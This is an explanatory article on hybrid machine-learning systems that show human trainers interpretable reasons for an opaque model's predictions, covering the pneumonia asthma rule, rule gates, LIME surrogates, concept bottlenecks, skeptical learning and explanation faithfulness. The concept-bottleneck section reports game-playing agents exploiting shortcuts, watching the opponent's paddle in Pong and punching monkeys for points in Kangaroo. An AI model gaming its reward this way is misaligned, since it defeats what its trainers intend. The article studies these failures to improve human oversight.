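# Hybrid systems that give human trainers reasons: pairing interpretable and opaque models

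## Why people who train models are shown reasons

Some machine-learning systems pair a transparent model with an opaque one. A person can follow how the transparent model works because it is, for example, a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted factors. Researchers also call such models "interpretable" or "intelligible". The opaque model is usually a neural network, and usually the more accurate of the two. The transparent model shows a person, the trainer, the reasons for a prediction. The trainer accepts or corrects those reasons, and the corrections then train the opaque model. These hybrid systems are built in the hope that people can teach a model better if they see why it makes a prediction than if they see only the prediction. Much of that hope goes back to a medical project of the mid-1990s.

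### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs less and is safer for patients in little danger. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another was a rule learner, a program that searches patient records for if-then rules. One of the rules it found was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

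Nobody needs medical training to find that odd. The team took the rule to the project's doctors, and Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls their answer. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, yet they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals treat them as high-risk from the start and often send them straight to intensive care. All this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. (This was the doctors' judgment from experience, and Caruana reports it with a "probably".)

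The rule was true of the records but dangerous as a guide to admission. All 14,199 patients in one of the project's two datasets were treated in hospital. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explained that anyone using such data has to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails for asthmatic patients, because hospital care kept their chance of dying low. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had given much the same warning in their paper on the rule learner, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Caruana points out that an insurer could correctly use the same pattern to estimate how much money to set aside.

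Caruana is "pretty sure" that the network had picked up the same pattern. He infers this from the fact that it had trained on the same records, not from looking inside it, which Cooper and colleagues (1997) called difficult. The team knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from its inputs. But they held back because it might have learned similar patterns that no rule had happened to reveal. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home.

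The researchers chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer transparent model on the 14,199 patients and showed that the worry about hidden patterns was reasonable. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed.

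### What the choice cost in accuracy

Choosing logistic regression over the neural network sacrificed much predictive performance on only one of the two datasets, though people usually describe the sacrifice as large. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on that dataset, and a lead for the network of only about 0.02 on the other. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

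The larger gap appears to come from Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), whose *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* gives scores of 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which include severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression also did worse with more data, scoring 0.828 when it learned from 1,200 patients and 0.774 when it learned from 1,601. Cooper and colleagues thought its method of selecting variables might explain the drop. The transparent rule learner scored 0.851, which is not significantly below the network's score.

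The asthma rule probably came from the other dataset, which covers 14,199 inpatients, because the newer model learned the pattern from that data and the variables behind the 2005 rules do not appear to include asthma. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared eight models on those inpatients and found error rates within one percentage point of each other. The newer transparent model later did only slightly better than logistic regression on the same dataset, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843.

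When each case has only a few dozen meaningful measurements, there may be no good reason to keep an opaque model. *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) recommends strongly considering transparent models for such problems. But text, sound and images can have millions of inputs, and transparent models are much less accurate on them. A hybrid system is meant to keep the network's accuracy on these problems while still giving reasons a person can read.

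### What trainers normally give a model

A model predicts from features, the recorded facts about a case, such as age or breathing rate. A label is the right answer for one case, such as whether the patient died. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that its predictions match the labels more closely.

Transparent and opaque models differ in how easily a person can read them. One of Ambrosino and colleagues' rules assigns a patient to the low-risk group if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. A doctor can dispute that rule line by line. The 1997 neural network was tiny by present standards, with about 600 weights, but no single weight meant anything to a doctor. Weld and Bansal suggest a useful test, by which a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. In a later version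 of their article, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, they added that the person should also be able to modify that response reliably, which matters a good deal to someone who trains models.

Some tasks, such as writing an essay or a chatbot's reply, have no single right answer to use as a label. For these, developers often use a reward signal, a number that scores the model's output, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score higher. In training from human feedback, trainers compare two replies and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and its score serves as the reward. Each pick carries very little information and doesn't show which sentence decided the trainer's choice.

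Human answers are expensive, so researchers try to choose their questions well. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which items to ask the trainer about, often the ones it is least certain of. Given three patients with predicted risks of 2%, 51% and 97%, it would ask about the patient at 51%. This reduces the number of labels needed, but Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that ordinary active learning doesn't show the trainer what the model has learned or how an answer affects it.

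More labels could not have fixed the asthma flaw, so someone had to object to the model's reason itself. The existing labels were correct, because the asthmatic patients really did survive, and more records from the same hospitals would have strengthened the pattern. Active learning would not have helped much either, because it selects cases the model is uncertain about, and the model rated asthmatic patients as clearly low-risk.

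### A reason in numbers

The simplest reasons come from a linear model, which multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds the results. Each product is that feature's contribution to the prediction. The list of contributions for one case is called a local explanation because it covers only that case, not the model's behavior in general.

In this example, an 80-year-old with asthma is breathing 30 times a minute. The weights below are invented for illustration. Their total is in log-odds, which range from minus to plus infinity and convert directly into a probability.

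| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | −2.2 |
| Decades of age above 50 | 3 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Breaths per minute above 20 | 10 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| History of asthma | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | −1.4 |

A total of −1.4 corresponds to a 20% risk of death. A doctor reading the table can see at once that the asthma line wrongly lowers the estimated risk. Setting its weight to zero raises the estimate to 31%, and reversing its sign raises it to 45%.

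Real models have far more lines than this, so a system usually displays only the few reasons that mattered most for the prediction. Caruana and colleagues did this for a second model, which had more than 4,000 terms and predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, the model gave a probability of 93%. The top reasons were sensible, since the patient had 40 inpatient visits in all, 19 of them in the past year. But the six reasons displayed add up to about 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and moving from an average patient to 93% takes nearly 5. The other 70% or so came from terms that were not displayed. Even when a model is transparent and its reasons are exact, a short list of them can leave out most of the prediction.

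A neural network has no such table to copy reasons from, because its features interact across layers and its weights do not each belong to one feature. Someone has to build a component that supplies the reasons, and Weld and Bansal see a difficulty with this because such an explanation inherently differs from how the system operates.

### The training loop

With reasons added, training becomes a cycle:

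prediction → reasons → trainer's response → update → next prediction

Teso and colleagues describe an early system, EluciDebug, which sorted email and let its users work through all four steps. Suppose it files a colleague's message about baseball under work. With labels alone, the user can only move the message to the personal folder and hope that the program learns the right thing from the correction. EluciDebug also displayed the words behind its decision and how much each counted. The user could raise or lower the importance of each word and see how the sorting changed.

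The last step was easy in EluciDebug because its classifier was transparent, so the user's edit directly changed the weights that made the next prediction. In a hybrid system, the trainer edits the interpretable model, but the prediction comes from the opaque one. If a doctor strikes out asthma as a reason for low risk, some procedure has to turn that edit into a change across a network's weights, and the change has to hold for patients the doctor has never seen.

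### The argument for hybrid systems

The case for building such systems comes down to five premises:

1. The reasons on display are the ones that the opaque model's prediction depends on.
2. Trainers who see these reasons give better feedback than trainers who don't.
3. They give enough of it to matter in training.
4. Their feedback changes the opaque model in the way they intended.
5. Trainers who see the reasons catch errors that they would otherwise have missed.

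The general claim that explanations help combines these separate claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

The team never established Premise 1 for the pneumonia network. The asthma rule came from the rule learner, and the team sensibly guessed that the network had learned it too, because both models had trained on the same records. Still, a trainer could make many careful corrections to reasons that the network doesn't use, and some of them might improve it by luck.

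The premises about feedback are easier to separate. Trainers might misread perfectly accurate reasons and give the same labels they would have given without them, in which case premise 2 fails. Or they might give excellent corrections but too few of them, because reading reasons takes time. A doctor who used to label a hundred cases in an hour may now label only twenty.

The asthma case again shows how premise 4 can fail. Caruana and colleagues list removing the asthma feature among the possible repairs to the network. In his 2017 account, Caruana says that removing such variables does not solve the problem, and he recommends keeping them in a model that people can read and edit. The later advice looks sounder, because the pneumonia records also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a network trained without the asthma feature could recover much of the same pattern from those. The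 trainer would have made the right correction in response to a true reason, but the predictions would hardly change.

Premise 5 is about oversight, meaning human checking that finds a model's errors and gets them corrected. The premise could fail even when training goes well. The model might improve steadily from its trainers' corrections while the same trainers approve its remaining mistakes because the reasons they are shown look sensible.

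It can also hold where premise 4 is never tested, which is roughly what happened in the pneumonia project. People read a rule, recognized a danger they would probably have missed in a table of accuracy scores, and decided not to use the network on patients, so nobody had to correct it. A hybrid system keeps the network in use, so people have to correct the flaw as well as find it.

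## Ways to connect a transparent model to an opaque one

Researchers have linked transparent models to opaque ones in at least five ways. The transparent component can make some of the predictions, imitate the opaque model, form one of its layers, check the trainer's labels, or supply labels for a first round of training. The choice matters because in some of these designs a trainer can read a clear reason and correct it, but the correction can leave the opaque model unchanged.

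### Rules that take the easy cases

The simplest link is a gate. Every case first goes to a short list of rules. If a rule fits, its conclusion becomes the prediction, and if none fits, the case passes to the opaque model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, print an example that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years:

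1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, which are flow charts of questions about the case. A person can follow one small tree but not hundreds at once.

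Researchers use "transparency" narrowly, to mean the share of cases that a hybrid system's rules cover. It ranges from 0 for an opaque model on its own to 1 for a rule list that covers every case. At a transparency of 0.8, four in five predictions come with a full reason and the rest come with none.

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start from an opaque model that someone has already trained and search for rules to put in front of it. They score each candidate set of rules like this, and lower is better:

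score = error + α₁ × conditions − α₂ × transparency

The error is the share of training cases that the combined system gets wrong. The conditions are the separate requirements in the rules, so the first rule in the list above has two. The builder picks α₁, which sets how much each condition adds to the score, and α₂, which sets how much covering more cases subtracts from it. With α₁ at 0.001 and α₂ at 0.1, for example, a new rule with three conditions that covers another 20% of cases adds 0.003 to the score and subtracts 0.02, a net change of −0.017 before any change in error. The rule is therefore worth adding if it raises the error rate by less than 1.7 percentage points.

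The search program starts with no rules and then adds or removes one at a time. It keeps every change that lowers the score and, early on, some that raise it, so that it doesn't settle too soon on a mediocre set. Wang and Lin treat the opaque model as fixed, so the program can only correct that model's mistakes by adding rules that cover those cases. They present this as an advantage, since the owner of a model can share its predictions without revealing how it works.

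On some datasets, adding the rules did not reduce accuracy. In one, the task was to predict delinquency from a survey of young people's exposure to violence. Two rules with seven conditions in total covered 80% of the cases, and the combined system was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the opaque model alone. On census data, accuracy barely changed until the rules covered about half the cases. But on two other datasets, about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more cases.

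Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, found that this kind of search gives the builder poor control over transparency. Two runs with the same settings can end with very different levels, and on census data a small change in one setting moved transparency from 0 to about a half. Their own method, HybridCORELS, lets the builder set a minimum transparency, such as 80% of the training cases. It then finds the provably best rule list that meets this minimum, given the candidate rules.

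HybridCORELS can train its rules and its opaque model in either order. If the opaque model is trained first, the program can choose rules that correct that model's mistakes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes earlier methods as also training the opaque model first. If the rules are trained first, the opaque model's mistakes are not yet known, so the program assumes the best case, in which that model will get everything right except where identical records carry different labels.

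Training the rules first lets the opaque model specialize in the cases they don't cover. Ferry and colleagues still train it on all the data, but they multiply the weight of each uncovered case by e^α. A mistake on such a case then counts 2.7 times as much as a mistake on any other at α = 1, and 7.4 times as much at α = 2. These moderate values helped most often, and the largest gain in the opaque part's accuracy on new data was 2.27 percentage points. The drawback is that neither part can correct the other's errors, because the rules determine which cases each part handles before the opaque model is trained.

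Both groups built the gate for prediction, not for training by people. A trainer who used such a gate would see an exact reason for each case a rule covers, because the rule produced the prediction. Editing the rule would change the predictions for those cases without changing the opaque model's weights.

Deleting a rule could even backfire. If the pneumonia team had used a gate and the doctors had deleted the rule that asthma lowers risk, the asthmatic patients would have passed to the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern. The doctors would have done better to add a rule that sent every asthmatic patient to hospital, so that none of them reached the network. If the network were trained after the rules, an edit would at least change which cases it concentrated on, but the network would still get no information about what was wrong with the reason.

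Hybrid systems can give reasons for some groups of people far more often than for others. Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained about 10,000 systems with each of four gate methods and compared how often the rules covered people of different ages, genders and races. In several settings the gap between two groups came close to 100 percentage points, so nearly everyone in one group got a rule and nearly everyone in the other got the opaque model. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. Limiting the gap during training shrank it with little loss of accuracy. Without such a limit, a trainer's corrections could mostly concern the groups that the rules cover.

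### A simple model that imitates the opaque one

A surrogate is a simple model that learns to reproduce the opaque model's predictions instead of the correct answers, and it can offer a reason for every case. A global surrogate imitates the opaque model on all inputs, so it has to summarize all of the model's behavior in a short form. Ferry and colleagues name Trepan (1995) and BETA (2017) as methods that explain a whole model. A local surrogate only has to match the opaque model around one case.

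The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It treats the opaque model as a sealed box that returns a prediction for any input. To explain why a classifier filed a message under "atheism", LIME works as follows:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
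3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. It fits a small linear model that predicts these probabilities from which words are present.

The weights in the linear model are the reasons. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model and x is the message. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

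Here z is one altered copy and z′ is the list of words still present in it. The proximity weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The weight is close to 1 for a near-identical copy and close to 0 for a distant one, and σ controls how quickly it falls with distance. The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words an explanation can use.

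Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of "atheism". The probability falls to 55% without the word "Posting", to 88% without "God", and to 53% without either. A linear model fits these four numbers exactly with a weight of 0.35 on "Posting" and 0.02 on "God". The weights show that the classifier relies far more on "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, than on "God".

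Ribeiro and colleagues found much the same thing in a real classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the test messages from its own dataset, but LIME's explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

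They then asked crowd workers with no machine-learning background to improve it. Each worker saw ten messages, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers removed those words from the inputs, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to more workers. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen. The classifiers improved more when the program picked messages that together covered many important words than when it picked messages at random. Workers also deleted more words, about 200 compared with 157.

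The workers read the surrogate, but their corrections changed the classifier's inputs. Editing the surrogate would have achieved nothing, because LIME fits a new one for every prediction. Somebody has to translate the objection into a change that retraining can use, which was easy here because the classifier's inputs were words. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A trainer can see that snow is the wrong reason but can't simply delete it, because no single input represents snow.

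A surrogate also can't show reasons that its vocabulary can't express. LIME explains a photograph by blanking out patches of it, so it cannot explain a model that calls photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint. Even within its vocabulary, a surrogate only approximates the opaque model, and the approximation may be inaccurate.

### Named concepts in the middle

If the wolf classifier had an internal quantity called "snow", the trainer would have something to correct. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, work in this way. One part of the model turns the raw input into a list of named concepts, and another part predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

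input → concepts → answer

The first part is usually an opaque network, and the second can be as simple as a weighted sum. A trainer can correct such a model in two ways. If the first part detects snow where there is only pale sand, the trainer can change the value for snow and see a new prediction for that picture. The trainer can also remove snow from the list of features so that no prediction can use it.

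Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the second kind of correction to programs that learn to play the video game *Pong*, in which the player has to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so a program can play well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. Ordinary neural networks apparently learned to do this. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the networks' scores fell to about the level of random play. Maps of the parts of the screen that mattered to the networks didn't reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

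The bottleneck version represented the game through concepts such as the distance between two objects, and its last step was a decision tree. The tree showed that the program chose its moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting program could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

This is a clear example of a correction that works, but the game made it easier than usual. The researchers read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the program didn't have to learn to recognize them. In a test with artificial detection errors, neural versions of the programs performed noticeably worse on only one of nine games. The final decision tree was also a kind of surrogate, since the researchers first trained a small neural network to choose the moves and then fitted the tree to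 imitate it. The tree then replaced the network and played the game itself, so its rules were the exact reasons for its moves, and no opaque model helped choose them.

Trainers can also use a model's concepts to shape its reward. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but programs score more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues, standing in for a human expert, added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the program then finished the level. The distance to the joey was already one of the program's concepts, so they only had to decide how much it should count.

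Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put a bottleneck inside the kind of reward model that developers use to train chatbots. Their model first scores each reply on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for a reply y to a prompt x is then a weighted sum:

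r(x, y) = w₁(x) × c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) × c₁₀(x, y)

Each c is a concept score and each w is its weight. The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in an answer about medicine than in a limerick. To predict which of two replies a person will prefer, the model converts the difference between the replies' rewards into a probability.

The trouble is the number of labels. A trainer who compares two replies normally answers one question, but here there are ten more, such as which reply is more truthful and which is more readable. Laguna and colleagues therefore have the program choose which concept questions to ask. Their best rule, expected information gain, picks the questions whose answers should teach the model most:

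gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question it is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The averages run over several plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.)

Suppose every version gives a 50% chance that the first reply is more readable. The average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The two replies are probably about equally readable, and a label would be close to a coin flip. Now suppose half the versions give 95% and the other half give 5%. The average is still 50%, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The gain is 0.71 bits, because a label would show which versions are wrong. A program that chose the questions with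 averages nearest 50% would treat these two alike.

With this rule, the model learned to predict the concept labels, which it displays as reasons, faster than with questions chosen at random. Choosing the questions with the highest variance in predicted concept scores made little difference. None of the rules clearly improved the model's predictions of which reply people would prefer. The labels came from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would answer such questions consistently or how quickly they would tire of them.

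Of the designs so far, the bottleneck lets a trainer correct the opaque model most directly, because a concept label retrains the network that predicts the concept. But the trainer still can't see how that network produced a score. If a reply scores highly on truthfulness because it is long and full of dates, the display will show only the truthfulness score. In Laguna and colleagues' model, a network also sets the weights, so the trainer can see how much each concept counted for a given prompt but not why.

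### A learner that questions the trainer

Trainers also make mistakes, which a transparent model can help catch. In skeptical learning, a person labels cases one by one while a second learner trains on the same labels. If the learner's own prediction for a new case differs from the person's label and its confidence is high enough, the system prompts the person to reconsider. The person can refuse, and the case and its final label become the next training example.

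The system decides when to ask by comparing two products:

skepticism = c(model's label) × a(model) − c(person's label) × a(person)

The first factor, c, is the model's confidence in each label. The second, a, is the fraction of times that a label became the final one when the model or the person proposed it. This track record starts at 1 for the person and 0 for the model, so the model raises no objections at first.

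A loan officer might refuse an application that the model would approve. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to "approve" and 20% to "refuse", people have accepted 90% of its past approvals, and 95% of the officer's past refusals have stood. The skepticism is then 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.53. If the threshold is 0.05, the system asks the officer to reconsider. On the first case, the model's track record would have counted as 0 and the officer's as 1. The same probabilities would have given 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1, or −0.2, and the system would have accepted the refusal.

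Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, build on this method. The learner in their system, Frank, is a decision tree that grows as labels arrive. When Frank questions a label, the person can ask for the branch of the tree behind its suggestion, or for similar cases that received one label or the other. Frank also runs three other checks:

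- A supervisor can write rules for clear-cut cases, which override the person's label.
- If an earlier case was identical except for a protected attribute such as sex, the person has to give both cases the same label.
- At regular intervals, Frank looks for unequal treatment of whole groups and offers old labels for revision.

The researchers tested Frank on simulated users. One always gave the correct label, one did so 75% of the time, one flipped a coin, and two followed simple statistical models. On a dataset about job promotions, the coin-flipper's labels were right 50% of the time without help. When this user accepted Frank's suggestions at random, 82% of the final labels were right, compared with 70% under ordinary skeptical learning. Answering "no" for everyone would have scored about 92%, because only 8% of the people in this dataset were promoted. The tree had also trained on a few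 hundred other labeled cases beforehand, so it wasn't learning only from the user's random labels.

The questions can make good trainers less accurate. The simulated expert whose own labels were always correct fell to 80% accuracy on census data after accepting Frank's suggestions at random. Mazzoni and colleagues reply that the "correct" labels in that dataset are biased, and that Frank made the final labels fairer. This is a reasonable point about fairness, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret.

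They also gave two of the simulated users explanations in the form of five artificial examples. These users accepted Frank's suggestion if they agreed with more than half of the examples. On census data, one user's acceptance rate rose from 52% to 94%, while the accuracy of the final labels fell from 79% to 77%. On the reoffending data, the same user's acceptance rate rose about as much, and accuracy fell from 60% to 53%. Mazzoni and colleagues take the higher acceptance as a sign that the explanations were satisfying, but the drop in accuracy suggests that it was not an improvement, at least for simulated users following this rule.

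Frank includes no opaque model. A builder could train a network on the labels collected with Frank, and each correction would improve the network's training data, but the trainer would never see the network's reasons. The tree's reasons describe the trainer's own past labeling, so skeptical learning is good at finding occasional slips but poor at finding consistent errors. If someone makes the same mistake every time, the tree will learn to repeat it and the system won't flag it.

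In *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024), Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti propose a follow-up in which the second learner labels new cases by itself once it has agreed with the person often enough and the person consents. It returns a case to the person when its confidence is low, and also returns some cases at random so that the person keeps checking. The proposal, which they have not tested, resembles learning to defer, an older approach in which the machine makes most decisions and passes the doubtful ones to a human.

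### Rules that supply the first concept labels

Concept bottlenecks need large numbers of concept labels, and most organizations have none. Many have old rule systems, written by experts, that contain some of the same knowledge. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues used such a rule system to train JOEL, a neural network that detects fraud at an online retailer.

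With help from fraud specialists, the researchers made about 300 links between the retailer's rules and 12 concepts. A rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week, for example, is linked to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". The researchers then ran the rules over 9.3 million past transactions and labeled each one with the concepts linked to the rules it triggered. This gave them rough labels without anyone reading a transaction.

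The network learned to predict the concepts and, from them, whether the transaction was fraudulent. The researchers also tested a network that predicted concepts and fraud side by side, but that design produced only one of the 15 best fraud detectors. In the intended workflow, a fraud analyst sees the risk score and the likely concepts, makes a decision, and marks the concepts that justified it. The system updates the network's weights after each batch of feedback. It uses the old rules only at the start, and human labels gradually correct what the network learned from them.

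The network predicted the concepts with a mean AUC of 0.84 on transactions that the rules had labeled. Three analysts then labeled 1,561 transactions by hand, and on a test set of 561 of these the network's mean AUC was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The network had learned the rules' definition of "suspicious items", which was quite different from the analysts' definition.

The model's mean AUC rose to 0.61 after it was trained on the other 1,000 human-labeled transactions. Most of the gain came from a few concepts, such as "suspicious items", which rose from 0.29 to 0.71, and "suspicious IP", which rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Four of the 12 concepts got worse, and four ended up below 0.5, including "nothing suspicious" and "good customer history". The researchers suspect that the analysts interpreted some concepts differently from one another. The old rules were also a poor training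 signal for signs of honest behavior, because they were written to catch fraud.

A thousand human labels therefore changed the explanations of a network already trained on millions of machine-made labels, which is encouraging. But the experiment didn't test the full loop. The analysts gave their labels in a separate campaign, after reviewing each transaction in their usual way, so the result doesn't show that seeing the network's reasons helped them. As with any bottleneck, the display also doesn't show how the network recognizes each concept. Balayan and colleagues add that a network can predict a concept without using the concept's meaning in its decision.

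### The five designs side by side

The last column lists who gave the corrections or labels in the experiments.

| Design | What the trainer sees | Where a correction lands | What stays hidden | Who gave feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The rule behind the prediction, if one applies | In the rules | All reasons for the cases that the rules leave over | Nobody |
| Surrogate | A few weighted features | In the opaque model's inputs or data, before retraining | Anything the simple model can't express | Crowd workers |
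| Concept bottleneck | Concept scores and how much each counts | In the concept predictor, or in the list of allowed concepts | How the network arrives at each score | GPT-4o, and researchers standing in for experts |
| Second learner | A rule or similar cases behind a suggested label | In the labels | The reasons of any opaque model that later trains on the labels | Simulated users |
| Rule-supervised explainer | A risk score and likely concepts | In the network's weights | How the network recognizes each concept | Three fraud analysts |

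## When a displayed reason is the model's own reason

All five designs show the trainer something, but premise 1 holds only if the opaque model's prediction depends on what the trainer sees. Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, is the degree of that dependence. The easiest way to measure it is to check whether a surrogate gives the same answers as the opaque model, but this check is too weak because two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

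### Agreement in predictions and agreement in reasons

Researchers can measure agreement in predictions by counting how often the surrogate and the opaque model give the same answer, but measuring agreement in reasons requires an experiment. A displayed reason implies what the opaque model's answer would be if a feature changed, so a researcher can change that feature, run the model again and compare its answer with the implied one.

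Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build a definition on this idea. They call an explanation faithful, for a given set of changes and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for each change, where Δ is the observed change in the model's output and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies.
- Validity: the model's training covered inputs like the changed ones.

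Suppose the −0.6 that asthma contributed to the 80-year-old patient's log-odds of death came from a surrogate for a neural network. If that reason is also the network's, removing asthma from the record should raise the network's log-odds by 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.1, the reason passes if they rise by 0.55. It fails if they rise by 0.05, even if the surrogate and the network both put the patient's risk at exactly 20%.

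Without validity, the experiment may not mean much, because a language model that has never seen a sentence with a gap may react to the gap itself rather than to the loss of the word. Most language models learn only to predict the next word, so their training doesn't include such gaps. Madsen and colleagues trained their model, Steerling-8B, by hiding words and having it fill them in, so a hidden word is a familiar input.

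### How a surrogate can miss the errors

Suppose an opaque model answers yes or no on 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A surrogate matches 92 of its predictions, but all 8 mismatches fall among those 10 errors.

| | Opaque model right | Opaque model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Surrogate gives the same answer | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Agreement | 100% | 20% | 92% |

The surrogate reproduces only 2 of the 10 errors the trainer needs to find. On the other 8 it gives the correct answer, presumably with sensible reasons, so a trainer who reads those reasons will see nothing to correct. If the mismatches had been spread evenly, the surrogate would have reproduced about 9 of the errors.

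The numbers are extreme, but the problem is to be expected, because a simple model that imitates a mostly accurate one will learn its broad patterns and can miss errors that are exceptions to them. Surrogates should do better with errors that are broad patterns, such as the atheism classifier's reliance on "Posting". A builder can check by reporting the surrogate's agreement with the opaque model separately for cases the opaque model gets wrong, though this requires correct labels.

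The system can also display both answers, which is an easy remedy. This makes the 8 mismatches visible, and in this example all 8 are errors, so the surrogate is very good at finding the errors even though it is nearly useless for explaining them.

### Reasons, hints and evidence

A mismatch between the surrogate and the opaque model is a hint. It can usefully direct the trainer's attention to a case even though the surrogate played no part in the opaque model's prediction. Calling a factor a key reason is a stronger claim, because it means the factor was among those that most influenced the model's prediction. Evidence differs from both because the trainer can check it without trusting the model.

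A faithful reason can also be useless to a trainer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the areas that counted towards "Siberian husky" and the other marks those that counted towards "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both maps may correctly show which parts of the picture the network used, but they give a trainer nothing to correct because they don't show how it used them.

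Developers can easily present a hint as a reason. Steerling-8B comes with a tool that finds training documents related to a piece of its output. Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, which built the model, writes in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that the company can trace which documents "drove" an output. But in the technical report, which Adebayo co-wrote, Madsen and colleagues say that the tool retrieves documents that resemble the output and that they do not claim those documents influenced it. A trainer could still use one of the documents as evidence by checking a fact against it.

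### Correlated features and rival models

The definition is harder to apply when two features occur together. Suppose pneumonia patients have wheezing on record exactly when they have asthma on record. The network uses only wheezing, which lowers the log-odds by 0.6. A surrogate fitted to these records could put −0.6 on wheezing, −0.6 on asthma, or −0.3 on each, and make the same predictions in all three cases.

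Determining which reason is right requires a patient with only one of the two medical conditions. The records contain no such patient, so a researcher would have to invent one unlike any the network was trained on. The agreement condition therefore requires a test that the validity condition rules out. The most honest display would name both medical conditions without specifying which one the network uses.

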